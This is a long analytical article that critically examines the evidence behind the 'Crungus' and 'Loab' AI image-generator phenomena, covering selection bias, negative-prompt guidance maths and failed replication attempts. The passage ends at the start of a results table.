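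| Built word | What the pictures showed | Fraser's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| snudgeoid | Robots in the style of Transformers | Kept |
| crashax | Dune buggies and other off-road vehicles | Kept |
| broomix | A Franco-Belgian comic character | Kept |
| crashor | (not described) | Excluded, contains "crash" |
| groomus | Weddings and grooming | Excluded, contains "groom" |
| drudgea | News and media | Excluded, Drudge Report |
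| skogum | Forests | Excluded, "skog" is Swedish for forest |

Fraser applied his rule inconsistently. He excluded "crashor" because "crash" is a complete English word, but kept "crashax", which also contains it. He excluded "groomus" because of "groom" but kept "broomix", although his own explanation of that word starts with brooms before moving on to Asterix and Obelix. Applied consistently, the rule would leave only "snudgeoid". Even that word takes its ending from "android" and "humanoid", and its pictures show robots, which suggests that the familiar suffix mostly determined the results.

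The count of perfect scores gives phonesthemes little support either. Seven of the 200 built words and two of the 100 random strings had perfect scores. An even spread would have given the built words six of the nine, and they would have got seven or more by chance over a third of the time. Fraser excluded both random strings, "gopis" because it means milkmaids in Hindu tradition and "coxen" because of an Australian parrot.

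The consonant string "wtxmtb" got a perfect score, which Fraser attributes to an accident of the tokenizer. He writes that one spurious hit among 50 is to be expected at a rate of 2%. His only evidence for that rate is the hit itself, but if the rate is right, 200 built words should produce about four perfect scores by accident, one more than the number of confirmed cryptids.

A prompt can also get a perfect score without producing one consistent subject, because each picture needs only one close match among the others from that prompt. Eight pairs of near-identical pictures, with a different subject in each pair, would score 1.0. Fraser reports that the three cryptids did look consistent across all 16 seeds, but that is his own judgement. He acknowledges that the measure captures similarity as CLIP computes it and that human raters would strengthen the result. CLIP was used in both making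 and scoring the pictures, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder of the same CLIP model whose picture encoder did the scoring.

### How Crungus did in its own hunt

Fraser doesn't print a score for "crungus". He says "mushroom" was the only one of the four known words to reach 1.0, and he gives the group's mean (0.6719), median (0.6875) and standard deviation (0.3202). Because every score is a multiple of 1/16, these figures are enough to work out the other three scores.

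The mean implies that the four scores add up to 43 sixteenths. "Mushroom" accounts for 16 of these, leaving 27 for the other three words. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two add up to 22 and the lowest must be 5. The standard deviation then fixes how far apart the middle two are. With the usual formula for a sample, the only pair that fits is 8 and 14:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(5-10.75)^2+(8-10.75)^2+(14-10.75)^2+(16-10.75)^2}{3}}\div 16\approx 0.3202$$

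So "crungus", "goblin" and "fungus" scored 0.3125, 0.5 and 0.875 in some order. "Crungus" therefore got at most 14 of 16, and possibly only 5, which is the median for Fraser's built words. Fraser introduces it as a word that reliably gave the same distinctive creature across seeds, models and platforms. He had the data to test the claim about seeds but left out the score for "crungus", which was below 16 of 16.

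A word could score low even if its pictures were consistent, because its Purity@1 score falls when another word leads to the same subject. Pictures of a fungus may have pictures of a mushroom as their nearest neighbours, and pictures of a Crungus may have pictures of a goblin. Fraser's recipe could also have produced "grungus" and "thrungus", which might well lead to the same sort of monster. The nearest neighbours of one word's pictures would then often be another word's, and all these words would score badly because the sounds had worked as he predicted. The pictures would show whether this had happened, but Fraser describes only those of the strings with perfect scores.

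He has not tested his three cryptids in other generators either, which he lists as a limitation of the work. Until someone does, "snudgeoid", like Crungus on the day of Kelly's post, is known to have a striking effect in only one model.

### Before and after June 2022

A fair test of "crungus" needs a model that could not have learned the word from the joke. Otherwise the pictures might come from training on copies of Kelly's grid captioned "Crungus", and the experiment would measure how famous the ogre had become.

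Stable Diffusion 1.5 seems to meet this requirement, although it came out after Kelly's post. Its CLIP text encoder dates from 2021, and its image part learned from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the internet. Fraser doesn't say when the makers of LAION-5B gathered the captions, but they released the collection in the spring of 2022, before anyone had posted a Crungus from Craiyon. The training data therefore almost certainly doesn't include the viral story. It may still include the word, which had been the name of a monster in a computer game since 2001, so Fraser can't know that his statement that no training data contained it is true.

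Models trained on later collections can't provide the same evidence. By the end of June 2022, news articles included the pictures, and captions linked the name to a hairy face. If a model trained on such pages draws the ogre, it may be responding to the letters, as Craiyon presumably did, or it may have learned the name from captioned pictures, as it learned "goblin". The pictures look the same in both cases. If it draws something else, that is weak evidence about the original, because a different tokenizer and different training pictures could change the result. The claim that Craiyon's second version no longer produced the Crungus has this problem, and no published evidence supports it.

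Researchers can avoid this problem by running old models, or by inventing new words with similar parts and keeping them off the internet until they have generated the pictures. Fraser's words "snudgeoid" and "crashax" had no Google results when he checked, but they now appear in his preprint next to pictures of robots and dune buggies, so he can't use them this way again.

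## Loab: the September 2022 thread, claim by claim

Readers could not check Swanson's thread about Loab the way they could check Kelly's ogres, by typing "crungus" into Craiyon. Swanson did not name her program, and she made most of the pictures from other pictures that only she had. Much of the thread is therefore her testimony, supported by the pictures she chose to post.

The story takes up 19 posts, and she later added more pictures. By her account, it went like this:

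| What went in | What came out |
|---|---|
| The prompt "Brando::-1" | A logo with the lettering DIGITA PNTICS |
| The prompt "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" | Pictures of one sad older woman with red cheeks |
| A picture of her and a friend's picture of a glass tunnel, without text | Scenes of extreme violence |
| Results of earlier crossings, mixed with other pictures | More pictures with a recognisable Loab |
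| Loab mixed with three or four other pictures at once | Pictures that distorted her or lost her, and sometimes her face again further down the line |

Swanson showed her readers the two prompts and a selection of pictures. She reported, without posting full results, that the program reproduced Loab more easily than most celebrities and that Loab came back after vanishing. To explain this, she conjectured that Loab is "an emergent island in the latent space" and lies close to gory imagery in what the model has learned.

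### The first pictures

Swanson told Waite that she began with a negative weight because she wanted to explore parts of the model's data "that might be anomalous". When "Brando::-1" gave her a logo, she wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Marlon Brando. When she tried it, she got several pictures of a "devastated-looking older woman" whose cheeks had triangles of what might be rosacea, a condition that reddens the skin. The name Loab came from the lettering on one of the pictures, which resembled an album cover.

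Her second prompt negated a four-word description of the logo, two words of which were gibberish. The logo itself was not part of the input, so she hadn't quite asked for its opposite, and there was little reason to expect Brando back.

Accounts differ on how often Swanson ran that prompt. Waite writes that the process produced four pictures. The science news site ScienceAlert reports that Swanson ran the prompt again and the same woman appeared, this time next to the word "loab". The Premier Daily, a less reliable secondary site, reports that she submitted it several times. In the thread, Swanson wrote only that she received "these off-putting images".

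Several runs with new seeds would be decent evidence that the prompt reliably led to this woman in this program, but four pictures are much weaker evidence. A prompt that produced her only 47% of the time would still produce her in all four pictures about one time in twenty. Swanson, like Kelly, may also have tried many other prompts first.

It is easy to explain why the program drew a face. Tisdale (2022) quotes Swanson's reasoning in *She Looks Like a Nice Computer-Generated Lady Having Some Rough Times*, an interview for the website Distractify. Swanson reasoned that the program was meant to produce an image as far as possible from a logo, and faces are so common in pictures that it was "not surprising it landed on a face". According to Tisdale, Swanson also thought that something like Loab was fairly common and only the gore was unusual.

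Loab's recurrence has a parallel in later research. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examines the pictures that Midjourney tends to produce when a prompt is ambiguous or the model doesn't recognise it. Very different prompts can produce nearly the same picture. One of these defaults, which the study calls "Lady-Birdhead", is a woman with a bird where her hat should be. Adding style words to the prompt changed the look of a default picture but kept its motif. Loab may have started as a default of this kind, since a model wouldn't recognise text like "DIGITA PNTICS". The parallel is loose, because Swanson's prompt told the program to avoid those words.

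### A glass tunnel and a lot of gore

Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* notes that the first pictures of Loab aren't very frightening. The horror began when Swanson combined one of them with a friend's picture. She quoted part of the friend's prompt, "hyper compressed glass tunnel surrounded by angels", in the style of the film director Wes Anderson, and marked two omissions. According to the thread, she combined the pictures without entering any text. The results included scenes of badly injured people, and she did not share the worst of them.

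How often this happened is unclear. Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI Generated Images* reports her claim that pictures derived from Loab "almost universally" turn to horror and gore. A week later she told Waite that it was "not uncommon" for Loab to reappear injured when combined with harmless pictures. The first phrase suggests nearly every picture, but the second could mean one in five. The thread also shows Loab as the video game character Kirby, as a bee and celebrating Pride month, and these pictures do not sound gory.

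Jackson Ryan's CNET article, reprinted in Fate as *AI Art Woman Haunting the Internet*, says that many pictures with a touch of Loab may have been much cheerier and not fit the thread. Ryan also points out that Swanson's undisclosed prompts may have contributed to the gore. This applies less to the tunnel crossing, because if she entered no text, the undisclosed words in the friend's prompt could affect the result only through the friend's picture.

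She did list the inputs for one later picture: a written request for vivid colour, the instruction "no dull", and an earlier picture she called "Loab Angel - Mindfreak - Larval form". She didn't ask for horror in the text, but the earlier picture, judging by its title, already contained a lot of it.

Gore can build up in this way without any special connection to Loab. Image generators of 2022 often got bodies wrong. In The Mary Sue's *Meet Supercomposite, Creator of The AI Demon Loab*, Swanson mentions removing extra limbs from some of her pictures. If a program blends a grieving face with a corridor full of winged figures, some of the faces and limbs will probably end up in the wrong places, and viewers will see injuries. If the artist then uses that picture as an input, the next one will show injured people too. All the violent pictures could have come from a single accident that the artist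 chose to build on.

To find what caused the gore, Swanson could have crossed the tunnel with pictures of other sad older women, crossed Loab and those women with the same fifty plain pictures, and kept every result. If crossing the tunnel with a different woman also produced gore, that would point to the tunnel or the blending. If most of the plain pictures produced gore with Loab but not with the other women, that would support Swanson's conjecture. The thread has no crossings without Loab or her descendants, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

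Her conjecture could also be true for a mundane reason. Red patches on a distressed face look a little like an injury, so Loab's numbers may well be closer to those of gory pictures than a smiling woman's are. To check, a researcher could run the program on slight variations of Loab's numbers, with no second picture, and count the violent results. They would need to do the same for other unhappy faces.

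### Why her face kept coming back

Swanson called the process cross-breeding. She wrote that "almost all descendent images contain a recognizable Loab" and that this held even when she no longer used the original.

Every stage used Loab as an input, either the original picture or a descendant of it. Leaving out the original makes little difference if the descendant already has her face. Read doubted that anyone should be surprised if parts of a creepy-looking woman persist when somebody keeps combining her with other pictures. No Film School's *Meet Loab, the AI Demon Now Haunting the Internet* quotes Forbes as saying that the program was not producing Loab for every negative prompt, because Swanson was adding the original picture to new prompts and other art.

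One might expect repeated mixing to dilute her, though. If each crossing took half its numbers from the descendant and half from an unrelated picture, Loab's share would halve each time, falling to about 3% after five crossings. That share is only a rough guide to what people see, because how Swanson's program weighted its inputs is unknown and a decoder draws a definite face rather than a faint one. If most images in an unselected set still showed a recognisable Loab after five crossings, that would be an interesting result.

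But Swanson chose which pictures to continue from, and selection can cancel out a great deal of dilution. Suppose that a picture with a Loab-like parent has a probability $p$ of looking like her, and that the likeness never returns once a line has lost it. If the artist makes $k$ pictures in each generation and continues from one that looks like Loab whenever there is one, the probability that the line still has her after $n$ generations is

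$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n$$

The inner bracket, $(1-p)^k$, is the probability that none of the $k$ pictures looks like her. With $p=0.5$ and one picture per generation, a line has about a 0.1% chance of still showing Loab after ten generations. With four pictures per generation the chance is 52%, and with sixteen it is over 99.9%. The program behaves the same way in all three cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why a face that persists under selection is weak evidence that the model is especially prone to producing it.

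The public also saw only a small part of the results. Swanson wrote that she had "at least a thousand images with her fingerprints on them". Twitter allowed four pictures in a post, so the story's 19 posts could hold at most 76, under 8% of a thousand. The pictures she added later raise that share, but she never said how she chose them. She told The Mary Sue that the pictures in the main part of the story were "not touched up", which rules out retouching but not selective posting.

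Her standard for recognising Loab was also loose. She wrote that the "Loabness" of the pictures was "undeniable" even when the red cheeks or other important features disappeared. If Loab can appear with or without the red cheeks, it is hard to see what would rule a picture out. A fairer method would fix the features in advance and ask people who don't know which pictures were derived from Loab to judge them.

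### Gone, and then back

Swanson's most interesting report is that Loab sometimes reappeared in a line of images after vanishing from it. Ordinary inheritance explains this less easily, because the immediate parent images supposedly no longer looked like her.

Pictures that seemed to have lost Loab may still have kept some of her traits. The numbers that represent a picture also describe its colours, hair, pose and mood, and viewers who look for red cheeks may not notice that the rest is still there. A later crossing could bring those traits together again. Her return may also have been chance. A few of Swanson's thousand pictures may have shown a long-haired woman who could pass for Loab, and Swanson would have come across them at unpredictable moments.

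Loab may have kept reappearing because later images inherited traces of her, or because the model had a tendency to draw her. One could test this by starting with other faces, combining them with the same partner pictures over several generations, and having the results judged blind. If Loab appeared only in images descended from her own, hidden inheritance would be the likely cause. If she also appeared in the other lines, that would be better evidence of a tendency to draw her than anything in the thread.

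Schroeder quotes an account called ai_curio, whose owner claimed to have been around for Loab's original creation and to be able to confirm "an actual anomaly in latent space that infects images". This supports Swanson's account of where the pictures came from. Swanson also posted what she offered as proof that Loab dated from April, but neither this nor ai_curio's statement shows how often the face returned.

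### Compared with celebrities

Swanson's best argument compares Loab with celebrities. She told PC Gamer that most celebrities get more distorted when she puts them through an image prompt, whereas Loab "pretty much stays the same" after several generations of feeding the results back in. She told Waite that variations of a celebrity's picture, made without naming the person, look "kind of like the celebrity but not quite", but that the program usually got the shape of Loab's cheeks, the shade of her skin and her expression right.

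This claim at least has a comparison group, which the rest of the thread lacks. If everything else was equal, it would mean that the program preserves some faces, including Loab's, better than others. Selection could not explain that unless Swanson kept trying longer with Loab than with the celebrities.

Loab and the celebrities probably differed in other ways that affected the comparison. People know celebrities' faces well enough to notice a slightly wrong nose, but nobody has a photograph of Loab to compare her with. Her bold features, such as the red triangles and the long dark hair, are also easier to store in a short list of numbers than the exact proportions that make an actor recognisable. The program had also made her in the first place, and a face it generated may pass through it again with less damage than a photograph from outside, much as saving a compressed photo a second time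 usually changes it less than the first save did.

A fair comparison would therefore include invented women from the same program, some of them with equally bold marks (a green stripe across the forehead would do). Each starting face would get the same number of variations with new seeds, and a random draw would decide which result goes back in. A face-recognition network could then score the likeness. It turns each face into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to two pictures of the same person. The usual score for two lists $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity,

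$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where the top multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom removes the effect of their overall size. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. If Loab's score stayed high over five or six rounds while the scores of the invented women fell, Swanson would be right that something about this face is unusual. Face recognition would fail on Loab as Kirby, so people would have to judge pictures like that one.

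Even this would not quite make Loab an attractor. Swanson told PC Gamer that a picture of Loab put through the program comes out as roughly Loab. For her to be an attractor, many other pictures would also have to turn into Loab after enough rounds. Swanson said only that the celebrities became distorted, not that they turned into Loab.

She added that the pattern seemed to hold for several AIs, perhaps because they all used CLIP in some way or because of a quirk in shared training pictures. But she said she hadn't "experimented extensively with it" and did not know exactly why it happened.

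### Loops that nobody steers

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) provides the best measurements of repeated generation without an artist. Its picture-and-caption loops started with 100 short scene descriptions that a search program had made as different from one another as it could. Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion, made the pictures, and a model called LLaVA wrote captions of up to 50 words.

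Hintze and colleagues ran all 100 starting points at seven temperatures, making 700 runs of 100 rounds each. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words in the captions. They measured change as one minus the cosine similarity of the texts. By the end, the descriptions were about 0.85 to 0.87 away from the starting texts, so little of the original content was left. The change from one round to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, at around 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest.

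They then sorted the 700 final descriptions into groups and found that 12 was the best number. These groups are the paper's "12 dominant motifs", which include stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Twelve is not a firm count, because the method divides any material into groups and the researchers pick the number after which further groups add little. With the same method, most single temperatures needed 15 to 20 groups, more than all seven temperatures together. Some of the 12, such as sports and action or domestic scenes and food, are also whole genres of picture, far broader than one woman with particular cheeks.

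One of their example runs began with a prompt about a prime minister poring over strategy documents, and the first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library became grander, and the run ended in a luxurious red room with nobody mentioned in it. Almost the reverse happened in the thread, where the woman stayed while the settings kept changing.

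The captions probably explain much of this difference. A fifty-word caption can record that a picture contains an older woman with red cheeks, but not her face, so the next picture would show somebody else. Across the combinations of models that Hintze and colleagues tried, the choice of captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much changed from round to round, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%. Swanson's first crossings used no captions, so the loops can't show whether one face would survive repeated crossing.

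Smaller studies suggest that a better test of Loab should score the face itself rather than the overall similarity of the pictures. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares loops that start from pictures of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. From the tenth generation on, fewer than 40% of the toilet pictures still contained a toilet. Fire hydrants showed the same trend, but the other subjects did not. Yet by overall similarity, toilets were the most stable of the six. A line of pictures can evidently stay similar overall while losing its subject, and the opposite may also be possible.

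*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) includes loops that start from photographs of emotional faces. From the second round on, CLIP generally gave each picture a similarity score above 0.75 when compared with the one before, though happy faces were an exception in the runs that started from text. This comparison misses slow drift, because each picture can closely resemble the last while the tenth shows a different person from the first. Loab's descendants would therefore need to be compared with the original picture.

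### An island at the edge

Swanson's thread bases its explanation on the negative prompt. She wrote that because she found Loab by moving away from something, Loab is made from traits "equally far away from something" that still form a cohesive concept. But distance alone can't explain why this particular woman appeared. On a map, the points equally far from Paris form a circle, and a space of hundreds of dimensions has vastly more directions to go in. Many different images could be equally far from a logo, so something else in the program must have determined which one came out.

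She called Loab an island "that we don't know how to locate with text queries", although she had found Loab using a text query with a negative weight. Presumably she meant that no ordinary description leads there. In a comment that The Premier Daily quotes, she guessed that Loab is very far from a lot of concepts, which makes it hard to get out of "her little spooky area in latent space". If the few things near Loab were violent, that would explain both her persistence and the gore.

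A researcher with access to the program could test whether Loab sits on an "island". They would start from the numbers that represent her, move away in random directions by larger and larger steps, and note where the face stops being recognisable. The word "island" would fit if her face lasted much further than the faces of other invented women. If it disappeared at about the same distance, her persistence when crossed with other images would have to come from the inputs and from Swanson's choices.

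### "I embellished the creepiness"

Swanson told CNET that the story was a creepypasta "since I embellished the creepiness", but that her thread described the process and the phenomena "totally accurately". These claims could both be true if every picture is genuine and every crossing happened as she described, but her selection made the horror look much more frequent than it was. Her claim of accuracy is hard to judge because the "phenomena" include how reliably Loab came back, which can't be checked without the pictures she left out.

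She did not say which parts she had embellished, though phrases like "She finds everyone sooner or later" and "Good luck sleeping tonight!" are obvious candidates. She was gentler about Loab outside the thread. She told Tisdale that Loab "looks like a nice computer-generated lady having some rough times" and that she wanted to be Loab's friend. When The Mary Sue asked whether she had expected the attention, she said she had "no idea Loab would blow up like it did" but "knew the Loab story was good". In the same interview, she said her art was exploring a question: if something she makes frightens people, "did I mean to do it or was it the AI?" In Loab's case she partly meant it, since she chose which pictures from each generation would be used to make more.

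In December 2023, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, hosted Swanson's talk *What I Learned from Loab*. The abstract describes Loab as "her AI-generated character", who arises in "certain" image models and "often" appears alongside macabre imagery. In the thread, Swanson had made the broader claim that Loab haunted "every image she touches".

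## Attempts to generate Loab again

People who want to repeat Swanson's experiment know her two prompts but not which program she used. According to the CNET article that Fate reprinted, she withheld the name because she didn't want to advertise the tool or "start some kind of viral trend" of people making gore with it. She also wanted to avoid shifting attention from the art to the model's makers, according to a later AFP story carried by Space Daily in January 2024.

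She also told CNET that her negative prompt would still produce Loab in the same program. The software had changed, so the exact technique no longer worked, but "you can work around it". The article doesn't explain how. A failed attempt by an outsider therefore proves little, since they may have had the wrong program, version or workaround. Pfefferkorn and Sunde point out that the secrecy makes it harder to establish how Loab came about and helps people imagine her as a ghost.

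### Was it Midjourney?

Midjourney is the usual guess for the generator that produced Loab. In *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*, a Hugging Face discussion named after Swanson's second prompt, one participant states that she was using Midjourney in April 2022, without giving any evidence. SVSUKE started another discussion there, *"LOAB :: -1" in the flesh*, and someone replied that this was a Midjourney prompt and that Midjourney had "allegedly" created Loab.

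The best evidence is the notation. In Midjourney, a double colon divides a prompt into parts, and a number after it sets the weight of the part before it. Midjourney's *Multi-Prompts & Weights* lists this feature for model versions 1 to 6.1. Versions 1 to 3 accept only whole numbers, so "::-1" has the right form even for version 1.

The date also fits Midjourney, which had invited testers by April 2022, although it did not open to the public until July. Stable Diffusion fits less well because it was not released publicly until August. In her thread, Swanson also treats Stable Diffusion as a second program, in which she tried Loab only after finding her elsewhere.

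Swanson had other tools, though. She told The Mary Sue that she started making pictures with Deep Daze and then VQGAN+CLIP, which artists ran as Python code, and that she still felt most at home with code. By the time of the interview she was also scripting her own functions, which would let her choose any notation she liked.

Her explanation of prompts also sounds more like VQGAN+CLIP than a diffusion model. She told Waite that the program was "optimising the image for maximum Brando-ness". VQGAN+CLIP works almost exactly this way, repeatedly adjusting one picture to raise the score CLIP gives it for the prompt. This is weak evidence against Midjourney, because people often describe diffusion models in the same loose way.

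Midjourney would also now reject both of Swanson's prompts, because the weights in a prompt must add up to more than zero and "Brando::-1" totals −1. "Still life painting:: fruit::-0.5" is allowed because the unmarked first part counts as 1, which makes the total 0.5. Changing the second part to "fruit::-2" brings the total to −1, and the program returns an error.

The rule may be newer than Loab. *Multi Prompts*, apparently a copy of older Midjourney documentation, already includes it. But AiTuts, a hobbyists' guide, gives an example with weights of 1 and −1, which add up to zero, and warns of "unpredictable results" rather than an error. This suggests Midjourney once accepted some prompts it now rejects, though it doesn't show that a lone negative weight worked in April 2022.

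If Midjourney allowed purely negative prompts in April 2022 and banned them later, Swanson's remark to CNET would make sense, because the exact prompt would have stopped working unless a positive part was added. However, most image generators changed a great deal between April and September 2022, so the remark could apply to almost any of them.

The abstract of Swanson's December 2023 congress talk describes it as non-technical and doesn't name the program she used. AFP reported in January 2024 that she still hadn't revealed it. Midjourney is the best guess, but she has not confirmed it.

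### What a lone negative weight computes

The guidance formula for an ordinary prompt can be extended to several parts with different weights. For parts $c_1$ to $c_k$ with weights $w_1$ to $w_k$, it becomes

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + s\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,(\epsilon_{c_i} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Each bracket is the difference that one part of the prompt makes to the prediction. The program multiplies it by that part's weight before adding it. If there is only one part and its weight is −1, this reduces to

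$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} - s\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

In the earlier example, the model predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, so an ordinary prompt with a scale of 3 gave 0.5. A negative prompt with the same scale gives 0.2 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1, which is equally far from 0.2 in the opposite direction.

This calculation includes no description of what the picture should show, so most of the content comes from the unprompted prediction, which reflects whatever was common in the training pictures. The negative prompt only removes things that the model associates with its words and adds things that tend to occur without those words.

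Swanson's statement that the program tries to make the image "as different from the prompt as possible" is an exaggeration for a diffusion model. In each round, the program steps away from the prompt by an amount that the scale controls, rather than searching for the most distant picture. The description fits VQGAN+CLIP better, because a negative weight there makes the program lower the picture's CLIP score as far as it can.

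Midjourney has not published how it calculates with the weights, but according to its documentation page *Multi Prompts*, giving three parts the weights 1, 1 and 1 has the same effect as giving them 2, 2 and 2. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide every weight by the total. A lone weight of −1 would then become 1, because it would be divided by itself, and the program would draw what the user wanted to avoid. A total of zero would be worse, because the program cannot divide by it. These would be good reasons for a rule that the total must be positive.

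A program could instead divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which leaves a lone weight of −1 unchanged. Whatever program Swanson used, it doesn't seem to have cancelled the minus sign, because her second prompt contained the words "skyline logo" and by her account she got portraits of a woman.

The workaround might look like "picture::2 DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", whose weights total 1. "Picture" is a very vague prompt, so its prediction should be close to the unprompted one. If its prediction is also 0.2 in the example, the positive part adds nothing and the result is −0.1, the same as with the negative prompt alone. If its prediction is 0.21, the result is 0.2 + 3 × (2 × 0.01 − 0.1) = −0.04, so even a bland positive part can make a noticeable difference.

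Midjourney's documentation still lists versions 1 to 3, so somebody with access to them could try this. If an unmodified version 2 produced portraits of a red-cheeked woman across a few dozen seeds, that would do much to identify the program and confirm Swanson's account. None of the attempts described below ran this test.

Stable Diffusion users can run almost the same calculation without special notation. Most programs for it have a separate box for a negative prompt, and the usual code puts that prompt's prediction, $\epsilon_n$, where the empty prompt's prediction would normally go. If the user leaves the main box empty, the formula is

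$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_n + s\,(\epsilon_{\varnothing} - \epsilon_n) = \epsilon_{\varnothing} - (s-1)\,(\epsilon_n - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

This is equivalent to a lone negative weight with the scale reduced by one. At a scale of 4, it gives 0.3 + 4 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.1, the same result as before. An attempt made this way would test Stable Diffusion rather than Swanson's program.

### Why the opposite of the logo wasn't Brando

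Swanson hoped that two negatives would bring her back to Marlon Brando, just as negating −3 gives 3. But her second prompt negated her description of the logo, not the logo itself.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two numbers describe every picture or text. The first is positive for faces and negative for lettering and buildings, and the second is positive for cheerful things and negative for gloomy ones. A picture made without a prompt is at (0, 0).

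| Stage | Position |
|---|---|
| "Brando" | (3, 1) |
| The exact opposite of "Brando" | (−3, −1) |
| The logo that the program draws | (−3, 1) |
| Swanson's description of the logo | (−2, 2) |
| The exact opposite of her description | (2, −2) |

The logo is not at the exact opposite point because the program has to draw something that looks like a picture, and few logos are gloomy. The description doesn't match the logo exactly either, since four words cannot cover everything in it and may suggest things it doesn't show. Reversing the description gives the point (2, −2), a gloomy face.

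The cosine similarity between that point and "Brando" measures how close she came in direction:

$$\frac{2\times 3 + (-2)\times 1}{\sqrt{2^2+(-2)^2}\,\sqrt{3^2+1^2}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.45$$

An exact return to Brando's direction would score 1. Only a description exactly opposite to "Brando" would lead back to him, and any other would lead to a different picture.

Real models use hundreds of numbers, which makes a return even less likely. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, above or below zero. CLIP doesn't position texts at random, but "Brando" and "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" probably have very little to do with each other. Negating one of two texts only changes the sign of their similarity, for example from 0.03 to −0.03, so the opposite of something unrelated to Brando is also unrelated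 to him.

Someone with the right program could test how much the gibberish "DIGITA PNTICS" mattered by negating fifty other descriptions of logos, each with different nonsense lettering. If many of them produced the same woman, she would be what that program tends to draw when steered away from logos, and the specific words would have little to do with her. If none did, the effect of those words would still need to be explained.

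### What people tried

The published attempts are informal, and most of them leave out something important.

| Who | Tool | Input | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant in *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1* | Stable Diffusion demo on Hugging Face | "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1", with and without a space before the colons | The demo ignored the weight and drew the words |
| SVSUKE | Apparently the same demo | "LOAB :: -1" | Posted as Loab "in the flesh" |
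| A user who replied to SVSUKE | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion | Not stated | No Loab |
| Jackson Ryan of CNET, in Fate | A generator "like Midjourney" | "Loab" | Various pictures, none of them showing her |
| Swanson, in her thread | Justin Pinkney's image-variation model for Stable Diffusion | Pictures of Loab | The model seemed to recognise Loab "extremely consistently" |
| Other creators, whose pictures Swanson retweeted | Not stated | Not stated | Pictures resembling Loab |

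The first user concluded that Swanson's account was "highly suspect", and another participant replied that she had made the whole story up. The demo could not support either claim because it treated the colons and the number as ordinary text, so the user was asking for the logo instead of steering the image away from it. The first user did wonder whether the negative weights belonged to "some different AI".

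The same user believed Swanson had said that the prompt "creates Loab every time". In the thread, Swanson wrote only that she had received pictures of the woman. People were attributing a stronger claim to her than the one she had made, though her line about Loab haunting every image encouraged them to.

Typing in Loab's name is also a poor test, because Swanson didn't find her that way. A participant in the discussion SVSUKE started pointed out that nobody should expect the name to produce her. These failures are therefore consistent with Swanson's account.

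The failures do count against the more exciting version of the story, in which Loab lives in AI generators generally and might turn up in anyone's pictures. Ryan concluded from his attempt that Loab is not "some demon haunting AI art generators", which is fair, since his prompt produced all sorts of other pictures.

### A model that had already seen her

Swanson's result with Pinkney's model comes closest to a successful repetition, but the model was given a picture of Loab. It takes the numbers that CLIP computes for a picture and uses them in place of a text prompt. If those numbers encode long dark hair, red cheeks and a miserable expression, a competent model will draw a woman with those features.

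The new pictures show that Stable Diffusion could draw Loab when given a numerical description of her. To show that it tended to produce her on its own, someone would have to generate her from inputs that didn't contain her.

The result is relevant to Swanson's claim that image prompting preserved Loab's likeness better than those of celebrities. Pinkney's model had not created Loab, so it did not have the advantage of reproducing its own work. If it also kept her face unusually well, then either her features are easy to record or CLIP represents them particularly clearly.

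Swanson didn't report how many variations she made or how other faces fared. Pinkney published the code and the model, so a researcher could easily use them to compare Loab with other invented women. If Loab ranked near the middle, she wouldn't be unusual in that model.

The look-alikes by other creators are even weaker evidence, because they appeared after Loab's face had spread widely on Twitter. An artist could have used a picture of her as input, or asked for a sad older woman with long hair and red triangles on her cheeks. A look-alike would be useful evidence only if its maker had published the full prompt and settings, and preferably the unsuccessful pictures too.

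### Marilyn Monroe without her name

In the first study of the preprint that also covers his search for new Crunguses, Fraser tried to get Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw Marilyn Monroe from a description alone, without her name or any photograph of her. His prompts listed features such as platinum blonde hair, a beauty mark and 1950s Hollywood glamour. In the first round, he judged that 9 of 111 pictures, or about 8%, came close to her.

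He then selected the closest pictures and used them to train a LoRA, a small add-on that adjusts a model without retraining all of it. Repeating this raised the share to about 60% in the second round and 70% in the third, but it fell to 53% in the fourth. Fraser chose which of its own pictures the program learned from, guided by a clear idea of Monroe. A person who has seen Loab can probably recreate her the same way.

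Another woman's face kept appearing during the early rounds. It matched some of the description but clearly wasn't Monroe's. Fraser calls it a competing attractor. Unlike Loab, it had no related gory images and never became famous. Fraser doesn't report how often it appeared, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that Swanson is not the only person to keep getting a woman nobody asked for.

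### Pushing away from Monroe

In the same study, Fraser also tested negative prompts, which is closer to Swanson's method. He used Stable Diffusion 1.5, at first without the add-on, and made ten pictures in each of three conditions with the same ten seeds. He described Monroe's opposite as a severe, angular woman with slicked black hair, under harsh office lighting, in the style of a 1980s corporate magazine.

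| Condition | Main prompt | Negative prompt | Faces detected | Mean similarity | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
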